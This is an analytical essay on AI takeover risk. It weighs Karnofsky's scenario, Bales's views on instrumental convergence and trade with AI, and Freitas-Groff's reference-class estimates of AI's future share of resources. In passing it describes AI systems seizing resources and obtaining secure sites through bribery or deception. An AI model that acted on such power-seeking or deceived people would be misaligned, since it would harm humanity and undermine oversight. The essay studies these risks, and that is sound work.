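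Alternatively, an AI system might take resources that people need without caring what people do. Any system strong enough to take them could do this. People have destroyed a lot of gorilla habitat this way, without wanting anything from the gorillas.

Losing power could also mean several things. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have no say in most of what happened, so in one sense they would have lost a great deal of power. But AI wouldn't control them the way people control gorillas, because humans could still decide how many people lived on Earth, and where.

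### Would AI have a reason to take control?

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and argues only that they could succeed. He thinks that is enough to justify worry, because very few things could bring down civilisation even if they tried. But a reason to take precautions isn't evidence that an attack is likely, since AI systems could be able to attack without wanting to.

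The main reply is instrumental convergence, but the strength of an AI's reason to gather resources depends on its goal. Bales compares a trading system asked for advice on one share within the next minute with a system told to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit. The first has little use for extra resources, while the second could always use more and might treat even slight human interference as an obstacle. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals. He guesses that AI won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

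Developers mostly select AI for being useful and obedient, which makes open hostility less likely. But customers also want agents that can pursue large projects for weeks without help, and such agents need broader goals than a system that answers one question at a time.

Most relations between species don't end with one destroying the other. People protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and rarely think about plankton. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily make people more dangerous to jellyfish, because technology that made jellyfish easy to kill might also make them easy to avoid. By this reasoning, a very capable AI system might cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

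The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a stronger species that ignores a weaker one still endangers it when both need the same resources. Settlers, for example, probably wiped out the Rocky Mountain locust without meaning to. People occupy much of the best land and use most of the world's electricity, so an AI system whose goals required a lot of either would have trouble getting it without taking some from them.

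AI systems might also lose less by trading with people than by fighting them. Nations often trade for each other's goods instead of seizing them, because even the winner of a war can suffer heavy losses. Unlike bees, an AI system that understands language can bargain with people. Bales adds that if people kept weapons that could do enough damage in return, even a purely selfish AI might prefer to leave people the means to live well.

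Trade protects people only while they have something worth buying or can defend what they own. Farm horses had no such protection once tractors could do their work.

### Does a takeover need so many copies?

Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies. A company that suddenly gained a hundred million capable workers would struggle to find and organise useful work for them all. Many products also need factories, physical tests and official approval, which extra copies can't speed up much. But a takeover wouldn't require every copy to be productive, since a few thousand with access to the right weapons or computer systems might do more damage than a hundred million answering customers' questions.

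Governments could make large numbers of AIs even less important. If rival states see AI as vital to their security, they may put it in guarded sites with their own power supplies, built to survive an attack. Governments would then have built the kind of secure headquarters that the AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario have to obtain by bribery or deception, and the staff would be trained to see foreign rivals as the main danger.

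This objection weakens one premise without making the conclusion less likely. If a takeover needs fewer copies, limits on chips and electricity offer less protection. Numbers would still help AI, because copies running in many countries would be hard to shut down all at once, and a large population could do the ordinary work of an economy after a takeover. With few copies, the argument depends more on superior ability, or on people having handed over power in advance.

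### Estimates from similar events

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to estimate the risk by treating the arrival of superhuman AI as one of a class of similar events. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He used the results of past events to estimate what share of humanity's resources AI would control. His estimates run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26% depending on the method. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 run from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages of 0.03% to 4%. The table shows his estimates of AI's share of resources after 50 years.

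| Comparison | What the figures measure | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Mostly shares of land and biomass, and declines in wildlife | Almost 0 to 50% | 6% |
| Governments and companies | Shares of spending, jobs and assets | 5% to 50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms society | 1% to 18% | 14% |
| Existing AI and automation | Projected share of the economy | 34% to 69% | 31% |

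The last row must contain a mistake, because an average can't be lower than every figure that goes into it.

The estimate based on species depends heavily on which species are included. Humans use about half of the world's land, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the only species in the class. Freitas-Groff also considers a class of all eight living great apes. The other seven have taken nothing comparable, so the average falls to about 6%. With all 450 or so primates, it is about 0.1%. The data can't show which class AI belongs to, since that depends largely on whether AI resembles humans in the ways that brought them control.

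He also had to guess how fast AI would act. He gave equal weight to two possibilities: that it would move at the speed of a biological species and take almost nothing in 50 years, or that it would have all of humanity's past effects within that time. This reduced the species estimate from 12% to 6%.

The figures also measure different things. Some of the species figures are shares of biomass, which is a poor measure of control. The figure for inventions is a probability, while most of the others are shares. An expected share of 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of all resources or has a one in five chance of controlling all of them, which are very different risks. AI might also manage the resources it controls in ways that people want.

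Freitas-Groff calls his work a rough starting point that readers should adjust. Good forecasters often begin with how often similar things have happened, and his method at least makes people state which past events they are relying on. His results are a fair reason neither to dismiss the risk as negligible nor to treat takeover as certain. They are poor evidence for any particular figure between 5% and 60%, especially since none of his past cases involved a group that had superior ability and could also be copied in minutes.

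### How far AI resembles a species

AI differs most clearly from animals in how it reproduces. A new copy does not need years to grow and learn, which removes the main reason that clever animals are seldom numerous. Copies may also cooperate more easily because they are similar, but they would share weaknesses for the same reason.

Other differences favour people. Developers can choose how to train a model, and they can test it and withdraw it. AI systems also depend on an industry that people still run. People and AI systems can make agreements in a shared language, although an AI system could also use it to deceive people.

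AI faces several of the same limits as animals. The supply of chips limits the number of copies, much as food limits the size of a herd. Extra copies help little if they repeat each other's work or mistakes. Superior ability leads to control only if it includes the right skills and there is some reason to use them. A large population also needs a way to settle its own conflicts to act as one group. Neighbouring ant colonies, for example, often fight each other.
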